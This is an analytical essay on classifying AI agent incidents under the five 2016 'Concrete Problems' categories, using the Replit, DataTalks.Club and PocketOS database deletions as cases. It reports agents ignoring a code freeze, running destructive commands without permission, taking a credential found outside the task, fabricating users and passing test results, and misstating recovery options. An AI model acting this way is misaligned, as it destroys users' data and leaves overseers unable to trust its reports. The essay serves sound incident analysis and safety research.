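# Classifying AI agent incidents under the five "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

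## The five problems of 2016 and how an incident gets assigned to one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line, and acts on the results. When an agent does damage, for example by deleting a company's production database (the live one its customers rely on), analysts often classify the failure under one of five headings from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. How reliable is this classification, and if a heading fits an incident afterwards, does that mean the paper predicted the incident?

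A database deletion in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a coding agent working on an infrastructure migration for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The agent ran "terraform destroy", a command that deletes the cloud resources listed in a state file, and the state file was out of date. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

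One could classify this incident as a side effect, because the task was a migration and the database was merely in the way. One could also classify it as distributional shift, because the agent acted on an outdated picture of the infrastructure, or as a failure of oversight, because nobody stopped the command before it ran. The published facts fit all three about equally well, as they do for the deletion by Replit's agent in July 2025. Choosing between them requires a closer reading of the 2016 definitions.

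### The definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation errors. An objective function is the formal quantity that training pushes a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this quantity is built from rewards. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) still treats the paper's list of five problems as the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem.

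The paper sorts its problems by "where in the process things went wrong" and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

Two of the five problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A negative side effect occurs when the objective covers one task and gives no weight to the rest of the environment. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster and doesn't reduce its reward. A penalty for broken vases would fix this case, but no designer can list every object that a robot might break.

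Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an easy way to satisfy its objective as written while defeating the objective's purpose. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes in an office, it might disable its own vision or cover the messes with material it cannot see through. Amodei and colleagues describe six ways such loopholes can arise, including rewards that depend on partial observations and ordinary bugs in complicated software. Another is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks success in normal circumstances stops tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard. For example, a designer might notice that a robot which cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain.

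Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, but evaluating it takes too many resources to do often. The right objective might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, while training has to rely on something easier to evaluate, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. In the robot example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's short announcement of the paper, describes the gap between these easier approximations and what people care about as an important source of accident risk.

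The remaining two problems arise even when the objective is correct. The system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or its model was not expressive enough. Safe exploration concerns the actions a system takes to learn about its environment. The system must sometimes try actions that do not look best on current information, but some do harm that far outweighs what it learns. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, for example, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

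Distributional shift is the difference between the situations a system trained on and the ones it meets later. Strategies the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model that trains on a distribution *p*₀ and then operates on a different distribution *p*\*. The model should often perform well on *p*\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The worst errors are those the system makes without any sign of doubt.

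These definitions imply a counterfactual test, though the paper does not present it as a procedure for classifying accidents. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if the system had learned perfectly from unlimited data. The fault lies in the objective if it would have, and in the learning process if not. For oversight, the question is instead whether the harm would have happened if it had been practical for the designers to evaluate the true objective every time. An investigator cannot answer either question from a description of the damage alone, however full.

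"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a research agenda, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced its five problems as long-term research questions. Overlap between problems is acceptable in a research agenda but not in a classification scheme. Some of the problems are also named after goals, so an incident filed under "safe exploration" or "scalable oversight" is one in which that goal was not met.

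### Overlaps and gaps

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out some of the overlaps. Limited oversight makes side effects worse, because a thorough evaluation might penalise a broken vase that a simpler one leaves out. It also makes reward hacking worse, because a careful inspector might recognise a trick that a simple check for visible dirt would reward. A single broken vase can therefore have a badly specified reward as its immediate cause, and the reward can be badly specified because a better evaluation was impractical. Safe exploration also overlaps with oversight. One proposed safeguard is to have a person check potentially unsafe exploratory actions, but the paper notes that there may be too many for people to check, or they may come too fast.

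The examples also overlap. A shorted electrical socket appears under side effects, and a wet mop in an outlet appears under exploration. In the discussion of reward hacking the robot covers a mess, and in the discussion of oversight it hides one under the rug. Excessive bleach illustrates Goodhart's law, while harsh cleaning materials carried over from a factory to an office illustrate distributional shift. The two behaviours in each pair would look nearly the same to an onlooker, so telling them apart requires knowing the history of the robot's objective and training.

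Some incidents fit none of the five problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents in a way that allows for "other" implementation errors, and it lists security, abuse, privacy and fairness as related topics outside its subject. If an agent leaks a file because an attacker hid an instruction in an email, the incident most naturally belongs under security.

Dishonesty is not one of the five either. Reward hacking covers a false appearance of success if that appearance earned reward, as with the hidden mess. But when an agent deletes a database and then reports that all is well, the false report has no category of its own. Researchers classifying incidents have recently found that they need one. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among issues reported by users on the code-sharing site GitHub. They labelled 86 of these "deception",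 meaning that the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. They labelled 53 "fabrication", which requires forged evidence such as a fake test log. Both labels describe the agent's output, and Al Hasan and Biswas state that neither implies anything about the model's intent.

### Causes and outcomes

The main obstacle to using the 2016 list on incidents is that the five problems are causes, located in design and training, while an incident report mostly describes behaviour and damage, such as what the agent ran, what disappeared and what it took to recover it.

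Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, ran into this obstacle when adding technical causes to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They write that exact causes are "seldom known by outsiders", so their annotators marked every label as either "known" or "potential". The annotators were doctoral-level specialists in machine learning and safety, yet 51% of their labels for the first 41 incidents were only "potential". That figure includes labels for a system's intended purpose, which is nearly always clear from a news story, so the share was presumably higher for causes alone. The annotators also assigned an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, which may be partly because some accidents had several real causes and partly because annotators could not rule candidates out.

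*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches three types of cause to the records that could reveal them. System factors include training data and learning methods, contextual factors include the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors are observable lapses, such as an agent overlooking an input. User prompts help identify contextual factors, while system documentation and change logs help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning and recorded actions are relevant to all three types, although the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The 2016 problems are mostly system factors, so the developer holds the decisive evidence for ruling them out, and public databases generally lack it.

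Ezell and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between their categories are not always clear. A reward function is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that the task defines, so an analyst might reasonably attribute a badly specified reward to either one. Full access to the records does not guarantee an answer either. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could inspect everything it had changed, but it concluded only that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, might have caused the flattery in combination.

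The alternative is to base categories on outcomes and observable mechanisms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records, separately codes who acted, how the event came to light, by what mechanism it happened and whether anyone suffered real harm. If a source doesn't provide a detail, the field is explicitly marked as empty. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly separate the type of failure from its contributing factors and its impact. Their label "destructive operation" requires only that the agent irreversibly deleted something without authorization, so a coder can verify it from a command history. However, such categories explain less about why an incident happened. Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 destructive operations, which is good evidence that users often report this kind of failure but doesn't show whether a better objective or broader training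 would have prevented it.

### What changes with a language-model agent

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems, and notes that some of its problems only make sense for reinforcement learning. Present-day agents fit that setting awkwardly because, although reinforcement learning usually contributes to their training, the training has normally stopped by the time they act on a customer's database.

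*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes how experience can influence an LLM agent through either the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its context (the text the model reads as it works). Memory-based agents keep the weights frozen and place notes or records of past attempts in the context, and developers apply reinforcement learning mainly before deployment. If the weights are fixed, training won't adjust the model in response to a destructive command it runs in a customer's system, so it seems odd to call that command exploration.

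The oddity is limited, because an agent with fixed weights can still learn within its context. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B, its own earlier attempts to read before each new task. Average success across four environments rose from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to the weights. (The same agents also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and verifying their work, so a bad habit can come from the context as well as from training.) An agent might therefore run a command to find out what it does. That would be exploration, but an analyst would have to show that the command served this function. Some products also have weights that change during use. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model trained on reward signals from user interactions, with a new version about every five hours.

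Reward hacking raises a different problem because outsiders cannot inspect the reward that a commercial model received in training. When an agent disables a failing test instead of repairing the code, it is reasonable to suspect that training rewarded passing tests, but this is to infer an unseen cause from behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how much easier the diagnosis is when an experimenter controls both the reward and the environment. It uses small text-based grid worlds, each with an observed reward that the agent can pursue and a hidden reward that scores the real safety objective. A high observed score with a low hidden one reveals the hack. The experiment also exposed the opposite error, in which behaviour looks safe by accident. In a test of whether models would accept interruption, high hidden scores came from models misunderstanding the environment.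 Outsiders usually have neither score for a deployed agent.

Classifying an incident also requires deciding what counts as the objective. If it is the user's prompt, then "migrate the infrastructure" is an objective that leaves out preserving the database. But the 2016 definition refers to a formal objective function that a designer specified, and a prompt is an input to a system that has already been trained. Anyone who classifies a database deletion as a negative side effect is taking a position on whether a prompt can be the objective, usually without saying so.

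### Strict and loose readings

Much disagreement about particular incidents comes from two ways of reading the same heading. On a strict reading, a category applies only if every condition in its 2016 definition is shown to hold. On a loose reading, it applies if the incident resembles the examples given for it. The strict conditions look roughly like this:

| Problem | What has to be shown | Where the evidence would lie |
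|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignored the thing harmed while the system pursued its task | The training reward, or the full prompt if a prompt counts as an objective |
| Reward hacking | The action scored well on the formal objective and defeated its purpose | The reward function and the score |
| Scalable oversight | A better evaluation was too costly to use often, and the cheaper substitute let the harm through | Records of what evaluators checked, and how often |
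| Safe exploration | The system took the action to learn about its environment | Training logs or reasoning traces |
| Distributional shift | The situation differed from training, and the difference caused the error | Training data, or a rerun in a familiar setting |

The DataTalks.Club deletion fits at least three of these problems if their definitions are read loosely. If they are read strictly, the published account establishes none of them, but that doesn't rule any of them out. A coder who marks a problem "not shown" is describing the evidence, and a developer with the training records might be able to change that to a yes or a no. Under the loose reading, which requires only a resemblance, a coder can assign distributional shift to almost any failure, because every company's infrastructure differs in some way from what the model trained on.

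Single-label coding permits one category per incident, and multi-label coding permits as many as fit. Al Hasan and Biswas chose multi-label coding because many of their incidents involved several failure modes. Kumar and colleagues allow several mechanism codes per record and designate one as primary, which records the overlap and still gives a simple count. For the 2016 list, a single label forces a choice between causes that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes as aggravating one another. Multiple labels avoid that choice, but if the categories are also read loosely, all five can fit any incident, and the labels then fail to distinguish one incident from another.

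A coder is a person or model that assigns incidents to categories, and whether two coders apply a scheme in the same way is measurable. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for the amount that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Suppose two coders each give one label to the same 20 incidents and agree on 14, an observed agreement of 0.70, and each uses "side effects" for 8 incidents and each of the other four headings for 3. Chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares for each heading, added up over all five headings, or (0.40 × 0.40) + 4 × (0.15 × 0.15) = 0.25. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement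 in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to grasp through disagreement. Here the coders disagree on 30% of incidents and chance would give 75%, so they disagree 0.4 times as often as chance would predict, and kappa is 1 − 0.4 = 0.60.

With the same 14 agreements, kappa falls to about 0.14 if both coders put 16 of the 20 incidents under side effects and one under each of the other headings, because chance agreement rises to 0.65. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two coders who share a loose reading of the headings may agree on every incident and be wrong about the cause of each.

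Plain kappa also assumes that categories are mutually exclusive, but multi-label coding lets an incident have several. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) reviews the usual fix, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and computes a kappa for each. Averaging these kappas fails if neither coder ever uses some category, because chance agreement on it is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. This could easily happen with safe exploration if strict coders classify incidents involving agents with fixed weights. Pooling avoids this by first averaging observed and chance agreement separately across categories, then applying the formula once.

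## Replit, July 2025: one deleted database under five headings

Two people classifying an incident must each decide what happened before they can agree on a label. Replit's coding agent deleted a database in July 2025, and the incident is a useful test case. Many outlets covered it and the company confirmed it, but nearly all the detail comes from one user's posts and from screenshots of the agent's messages.

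### What happened

Replit is a Californian company whose platform lets people build and host software by describing what they want in ordinary language and leaving the code to an AI, a practice called "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025. He began posting about the trial on 11 July and hoped to have a working app within 30 days, according to Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. An interview quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the app as a front end for a database of business contacts. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

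Problems started well before the deletion. By day four, Gil writes, the agent was overwriting parts of the app to fix bugs, generating false reports and adding invented people to the database. Lemkin tried to stop the unrequested changes with a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to alter the software. On Replit this was only an instruction, in a file named replit.md, to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from Lemkin's screenshots. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters and adds that Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze.

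On 17 July, day eight of the trial by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent had been deceptive all day. The agent then deleted the production database's records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. In an 18 July post embedded in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin placed the deletion at the end of the previous day's work. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he discovered it on day nine. The two accounts are compatible if the agent deleted the data late on 17 July and Lemkin found out the next day.

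When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that the database had "appeared empty" and that it had "panicked" and run "npm run db:push" without permission. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data, according to Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*. The lasting damage was therefore modest. Heise online describes the app as a demo that contained real data and estimates that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

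Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to Fortune, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. Until then, Replit apps had used one database for both development and live customer data, as Replit acknowledged in a blog post that PulseAugur excerpts. *Development and production*, in Replit's 2026 documentation, describes a published app as having its own production database.

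### How far to trust the agent's account

Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, and Replit's blog post establishes that development and production shared a database. The agent's own messages are the public evidence for the command it ran, the empty query results and the reason it acted.

Those messages are weak evidence. Lemkin obtained the confession by asking a leading question, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent then wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was about a week old. It also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, which the rollback disproved. When Lemkin prompted it to rate the severity of its conduct, it answered 95 out of 100. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known more about how AI systems "lie", he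 would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database.

The story also has a gap. If the database was empty before the agent ran its command, the command cannot have removed the records. If it only appeared empty, a query or connection had already failed, and none of the public explanations identifies that fault. A log of the session would probably show which happened, but Lemkin did not post the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. The tests below provisionally accept the agent's account because there is no better one.

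### When the agent invented 4,000 users

Lemkin also said that the agent had invented about 4,000 people. Many reports describe this as a cover-up. The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) ends with the agent lying "to cover its tracks". The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) also places the fabrication after the deletion.

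The dates indicate that the invented users came before the deletion, in which case they cannot have covered it up. Business Insider attributed the claim about them to an episode of 20VC, a venture capital podcast on which Lemkin is a regular guest. 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025) is dated 17 July, and 20VC (2025) posted it on YouTube at 13:59 UTC, or 6:59 a.m. in California. Lemkin had hardly begun the day's work on the app, which ended with the deletion. 20VC's *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025) discusses the aftermath, but it came out on 24 July, too late to be the episode Business Insider cited.

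This dating depends on Business Insider having attributed the claim correctly. Other evidence supports it, though. Gil has the agent inventing people by day four, and Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* places Lemkin's complaint about fake data and fake reports on the day before the deletion. None of the posts by Lemkin that these outlets quote puts the invented users afterwards. (A video in which Lemkin says that the agent lied "all weekend", quoted by Cybernews, doesn't help, because the trial included one weekend before the deletion and another followed it.)

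The agent may still have concealed the deletion in another way. Lemkin wrote that it hid what had happened and falsely reported that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, had passed. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that he found out only when a batch job failed. So the evidence for a cover-up is a false test report and Lemkin's interpretation of it. The 4,000 users are part of an earlier problem, in which the agent made an unfinished app look as though it worked.

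### Negative side effects

The loss of the records could have been incidental to what the agent was doing or a means of doing it, depending on what the command did. "npm run db:push" runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "db:push", so the name alone does not establish what happened. But commands with similar names are common. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a post by the database tool company Prisma, describes several that change a database to match the schema in the code (its description of which tables and columns should exist) and delete any data that no longer fits.

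If Lemkin's script ran one of these, the agent was probably trying to repair a database that looked broken and deleted the records as a by-product. Analytics India Magazine reported that the agent also admitted assuming the push would be safe, which supports this reading. The repair didn't require deleting the records, so the available evidence supports classifying the deletion as a side effect.

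The deletion is an odd example of a side effect, though. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while carrying a box across a room. The vase has nothing to do with the robot's job, but the database was what the agent was working on, so the closer comparison is a robot that drops the box.

The strict reading also requires an objective that gave no weight to the thing harmed. If Lemkin's instructions count as the objective, this condition fails, because they prohibited changes without permission. If the objective is the reward used in training, the condition depends on whether that reward penalised unrequested changes to a user's data, which neither Masad's statements nor Lemkin's posts address. The strict verdict is therefore "not shown", though it would be "no" for a coder who treats the prompt as the objective.

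On a loose reading, the side effects category fits easily, since the agent damaged something valuable in the course of other work. The freeze strengthens the resemblance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers measuring side effects by comparing what an agent does with what would have happened under a passive policy, but warns that this baseline is hard to define because suddenly stopping can itself do harm, as when a robot is carrying something heavy. Here the user had defined the baseline by telling the agent to change nothing, so the whole deletion counts as unwanted impact.

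Replit's remedy of separating the databases also resembles one of the paper's proposals, which is to discourage agents from getting into positions where they could easily do damage. The paper's example is a robot carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. But the resemblance is little help in identifying the cause of the incident, because separation would have protected the live records whatever had led the agent to run the command.

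### Reward hacking

The deletion would count as reward hacking only if it scored well on some formal objective while defeating that objective's purpose. It is hard to see which objective that could be, since an app with no records is less likely to pass its tests or please its user. If the agent was rewarded for making error messages disappear, a push might have earned that reward by bringing the database back into line with the code, but the public accounts contain no sign of such an error or such a reward. The strict verdict is therefore "not shown". The loose verdict is "no", because the deletion doesn't resemble the 2016 examples, in which the robot ends up with something that looks like success.

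The fake reports and invented users resemble the paper's examples of reward hacking. A contacts app full of plausible people looks finished, much as an office looks clean when a robot has covered the mess. Lemkin later concluded, in a summary on SaaStr's site, that Claude "lies" to make the user happy, especially once the user has asked three times. This is roughly a reward-hacking hypothesis, in which the reward is user approval and the intended goal is a working app.

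To confirm the hypothesis, an investigator would need to know how Anthropic rewarded the models during training and whether invented results earned high scores. Lemkin observed only the models' behaviour, which could have other causes. For instance, developers often fill unfinished apps with sample records to test the screens, and a model that had learned this habit might invent people without having been rewarded for deception. This would explain the false reports less well.

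"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes a designer who writes the objective and deploys the system. In the Replit case, three parties shared that role. Anthropic trained the models, Replit built the agent around them and gave it its tools, and Lemkin wrote the rules in replit.md. A flaw in any of the three parties' work could have produced the command that deleted the database, so anyone who classifies the deletion as reward hacking would have to specify whose reward the agent hacked.

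### Scalable oversight

An agent that ignores a freeze is a failure of oversight in the everyday sense. The oversight problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is narrower and covers only objectives that take too many resources to evaluate often.

It is easy to check whether an agent obeys a freeze. A program can detect commands that would write to the database during the freeze and block them, whatever the agent's reasons. Software companies have long done this with permissions. Ordinary access control failed on 17 July because an agent doing development work had credentials that could alter live data, and the only restriction was an instruction in a text file.

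Replit's response supports this interpretation. A spokesperson quoted in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) called sandboxing, which confines the agent to a development environment, the key mitigation. The spokesperson added that developers could previously separate the development and production databases manually, and that Replit would now do it automatically. SaaStr concedes that it had never imagined that one database served both purposes. The hazard that these accounts blame for the harm was therefore a default setting in the environment that the customer didn't know about.

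The hazard of a shared database doesn't fit any of the five problems. It also falls outside the paper's catch-all for other implementation errors, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" limits that phrase to errors related to machine learning, and a shared database would be just as dangerous if a careless human contractor were using it.

The length of the session is a better argument for scalable oversight. Lemkin worked with the agent for about 100 hours and could not read all the code it produced. He judged progress by its reports and tests, some of which were false. One lesson he posted was that the user of such a tool has to accept a new role as its quality tester. If Anthropic or Replit faced the same difficulty in training, and graded long sessions by their apparent results because full inspection was impractical, an agent could have learned to break standing rules without being penalised.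 That would meet the strict definition, but showing it would require records of what the evaluators checked, so the strict verdict is "not shown".

The incident counts as scalable oversight if the coder doesn't require that the agent's behavior be impractical to evaluate often. Lemkin's agent deleted something valuable without asking, much as the office robot might throw out a stray cellphone. Asking would have been easy here, since Lemkin had repeatedly requested it.

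### Safe exploration

An agent with fixed weights can still explore, so the question is what purpose the command served.

By the agent's account, it first queried the database and received empty results. This was a harmless attempt to learn about its environment. The agent then ran the push, which changes a database and is a poor way to inspect one. To explore usefully at that point, it might have checked which database the app was connected to or counted the rows in another table. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had assumed the push was safe. If this account is right, the push was an attempted repair based on a false belief.

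The evidence thus leans against classifying the deletion under safe exploration, but all of it comes from messages the agent generated after the event. The reasoning it produced just before running the command would be better evidence, especially if it included a plan to try the push and see whether the records reappeared. Without that reasoning, the strict verdict is that a safe exploration failure has not been shown.

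A coder who reads "safe exploration" loosely could still answer "yes", because Replit's agent, like the robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet, tried something without appreciating how badly it could turn out. This is the weakest of the loose matches because it ignores the reason for the action, which distinguishes exploration from other mistakes. A coder who applied this reading consistently would have to count most accidents involving an unfamiliar command.

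### Distributional shift

The public accounts of the incident don't describe the data or practice environments Anthropic used to train the two models, so anyone classifying the incident can only guess which features of Lemkin's project fell outside the training distribution. Two candidates are the length of the session and the empty query results.

A more specific guess is that the models had mostly encountered commands like push in projects with disposable data. Prisma explains that developers are supposed to use such commands during development, where losing data rarely matters, but that to an agent they can look like a reasonable way to update a live database. If the guess is right, running one on a live database would carry a sensible habit into a dangerous setting, like using an office-cleaning strategy on a factory floor. This is the most plausible way to connect the known facts to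 one of the five problems, but it holds only if the script ran such a command and the training data had this pattern, and neither is known.

Because development and production were the same database, the agent may have had no signal that it was handling live records. The agent later called the data "real business data", but by then Lemkin had told it what it had destroyed. If it could not have distinguished the live setting from a test setting, broader training alone might not have helped, because a system can detect a change in its situation only if something observable has changed.

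Nor does a false belief about the data explain why the agent ignored the freeze. The rule in replit.md required permission for any change, whether or not the data was valuable. An agent that took the database for a disposable copy would have broken the rule just the same, only with less damage. Distributional shift might therefore account for the harm while leaving the disobedience unexplained. (Researchers have since rebuilt this incident under controlled conditions, which allows them to vary such features one at a time.)

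The strict verdict is "not shown", and the loose verdict is "yes". A classification in the AI Incident Database comes close to the loose verdict. *Incident 1152* has a machine-assigned label from a different taxonomy, "lack of capability or robustness", and a judgement that the harm was unintentional. The 2016 paper uses "robustness" for handling distributional shift, but the label also covers agents that lack capability even in the setting they were trained on.

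### Where the false statements fit

The reports describe at least three kinds of false statement, which probably have different causes. Before the deletion, the agent invented people and produced false reports. Lemkin says that around the time of the deletion, it reported that failing tests had passed. Afterwards, it said that nobody could recover the data.

The invented people and the false test results may count as reward hacking, for the reasons given above. They also resemble the oversight example in which a robot hides a mess under a rug, because they misled the person who was supposed to be checking the work. On a strict reading, to include them under either heading, a coder would need information about the agent's training that the incident does not reveal. If the agent had invented the 4,000 users after the deletion, as press accounts mistakenly said, the case for an oversight failure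 would be stronger, because the agent would have been producing false evidence about a specific harm. A coder who relied on those accounts might therefore classify the incident differently.

The statement about recovery is different because it made the damage sound permanent, and an agent trying to hide damage has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Lemkin seems to have been torn between two explanations. In a post quoted in 80 Level's *AI coding tool deletes months of work for developer*, he asked why Replit had "lied" and also why it had not known how its own rollback feature worked, though it was not lying if it did not know.

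Replit attributed the agent's false claim about rollback to ignorance. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and the company called the claim a hallucination, meaning a false statement that the model generated without any basis. The Stack noted that Replit's public quick-start guide clearly described rollback, including that it restores the database. This makes the error more embarrassing for Replit but doesn't show that the agent had read the guide. Distributional shift is the closest of the five headings because the agent showed no sign of doubt, but a coder has to stretch the definition to include this error. A model can be confidently wrong about a product's features simply because it never learned them, without any change in its circumstances.

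Al Hasan and Biswas's labels, which were made for this purpose, work better. "Fabrication" covers the forged reports, and "deception" covers the agent's claims that tests had passed and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Neither label implies intent, so both suit a case in which the agent's motives are unknown and it may not make sense to speak of motives at all.

Leaving out the false statements would make the incident fit the 2016 categories more easily but would omit much of the harm. SaaStr says the claim about rollback nearly kept it from recovering the data. Because of the earlier fabrications, Lemkin already had no reliable way to tell whether the app worked. Kriti Goyal, a machine learning engineer quoted by The Cyber Express, listed failures to follow instructions and to be truthful alongside the technical error, and noted that traditional software tests are not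 designed to catch such failures.

Including the statements in a single set of labels for the whole incident causes a different problem. Someone who later finds "reward hacking" attached to Incident 1152 would naturally assume that the agent had deleted the database to earn a reward, and almost nothing supports that. It is better to code the deletion and the false statements separately:

| Problem | Deletion, strict | Deletion, loose | False statements, strict | False statements, loose |
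|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Not shown ("no" if the prompt is the objective) | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Reward hacking | Not shown | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Safe exploration | Not shown; evidence leans against | Yes, weakly | Not shown | No |
| Distributional shift | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| **Categories that apply** | **0 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **0 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

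For the incident as a whole, the strict reading gives no categories and the loose reading gives all five.

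## PocketOS, an Amazon outage and a deleted television season: incidents whose cause is disputed

Replit confirmed that its agent had deleted a customer's data, so classifying that incident starts from an agreed event. The parties to three other incidents, between December 2025 and October 2026, agree on less. At PocketOS, a small software company, there is little doubt that an agent deleted the database, but decisions by several companies made the deletion possible. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about whether an AI tool or a badly configured permission caused an outage. A Swedish broadcaster denies that AI was responsible for the loss of a television season.

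### PocketOS: from a login error to a lost database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups the previous afternoon. The agent did this in nine seconds with one call to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data.

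A blog post on bubbles.town, which dates Crane's report to 25 April 2026, describes the sequence of events. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of a live system, when it found that its login details did not match those the system expected. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It then searched for a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

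PocketOS had the token for adding and removing custom web domains, but the token could also delete production volumes. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation, and nothing restricted the token to a single environment. Railway also kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it.

Deleting a volume is a sensible way to fix a staging fault only if the volume holds nothing but staging data. The agent must have either guessed that this was true or not considered the question.

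Each link in this chain suggests a different classification:

| Link | Who could have changed it | Category on a loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch in staging | PocketOS | Distributional shift, if the fault was unlike those in training |
| Decision to repair it by deleting a volume | Anthropic, Cursor | Negative side effects |
| Search for a token outside the task | Anthropic, Cursor | Negative side effects |
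| Token with authority over production | Railway, PocketOS | None |
| Guess that the deletion would affect only staging | Anthropic, Cursor | Distributional shift or safe exploration |
| No confirmation step | Railway | Scalable oversight |
| Backups on the same volume | Railway | None |

The main difference between PocketOS and Replit is that the PocketOS agent searched for a token, while the Replit agent already had the credentials it needed to do damage. An agent that takes a token it was not given puts itself in the kind of dangerous position that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) advises designers to discourage. On a loose reading, the incident fits the side effects category well. On a strict reading, the person classifying it would still need to know whether the model's training gave any weight to staying within the access a task requires.

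The agent's guess about scope could be classified as distributional shift, because it acted on a false belief without any sign of doubt, or as unsafe exploration, because it tried something without knowing what would happen. Its purpose, however, was apparently repair, as in the Replit case. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the situation differed from the model's training in a way that explains the error.

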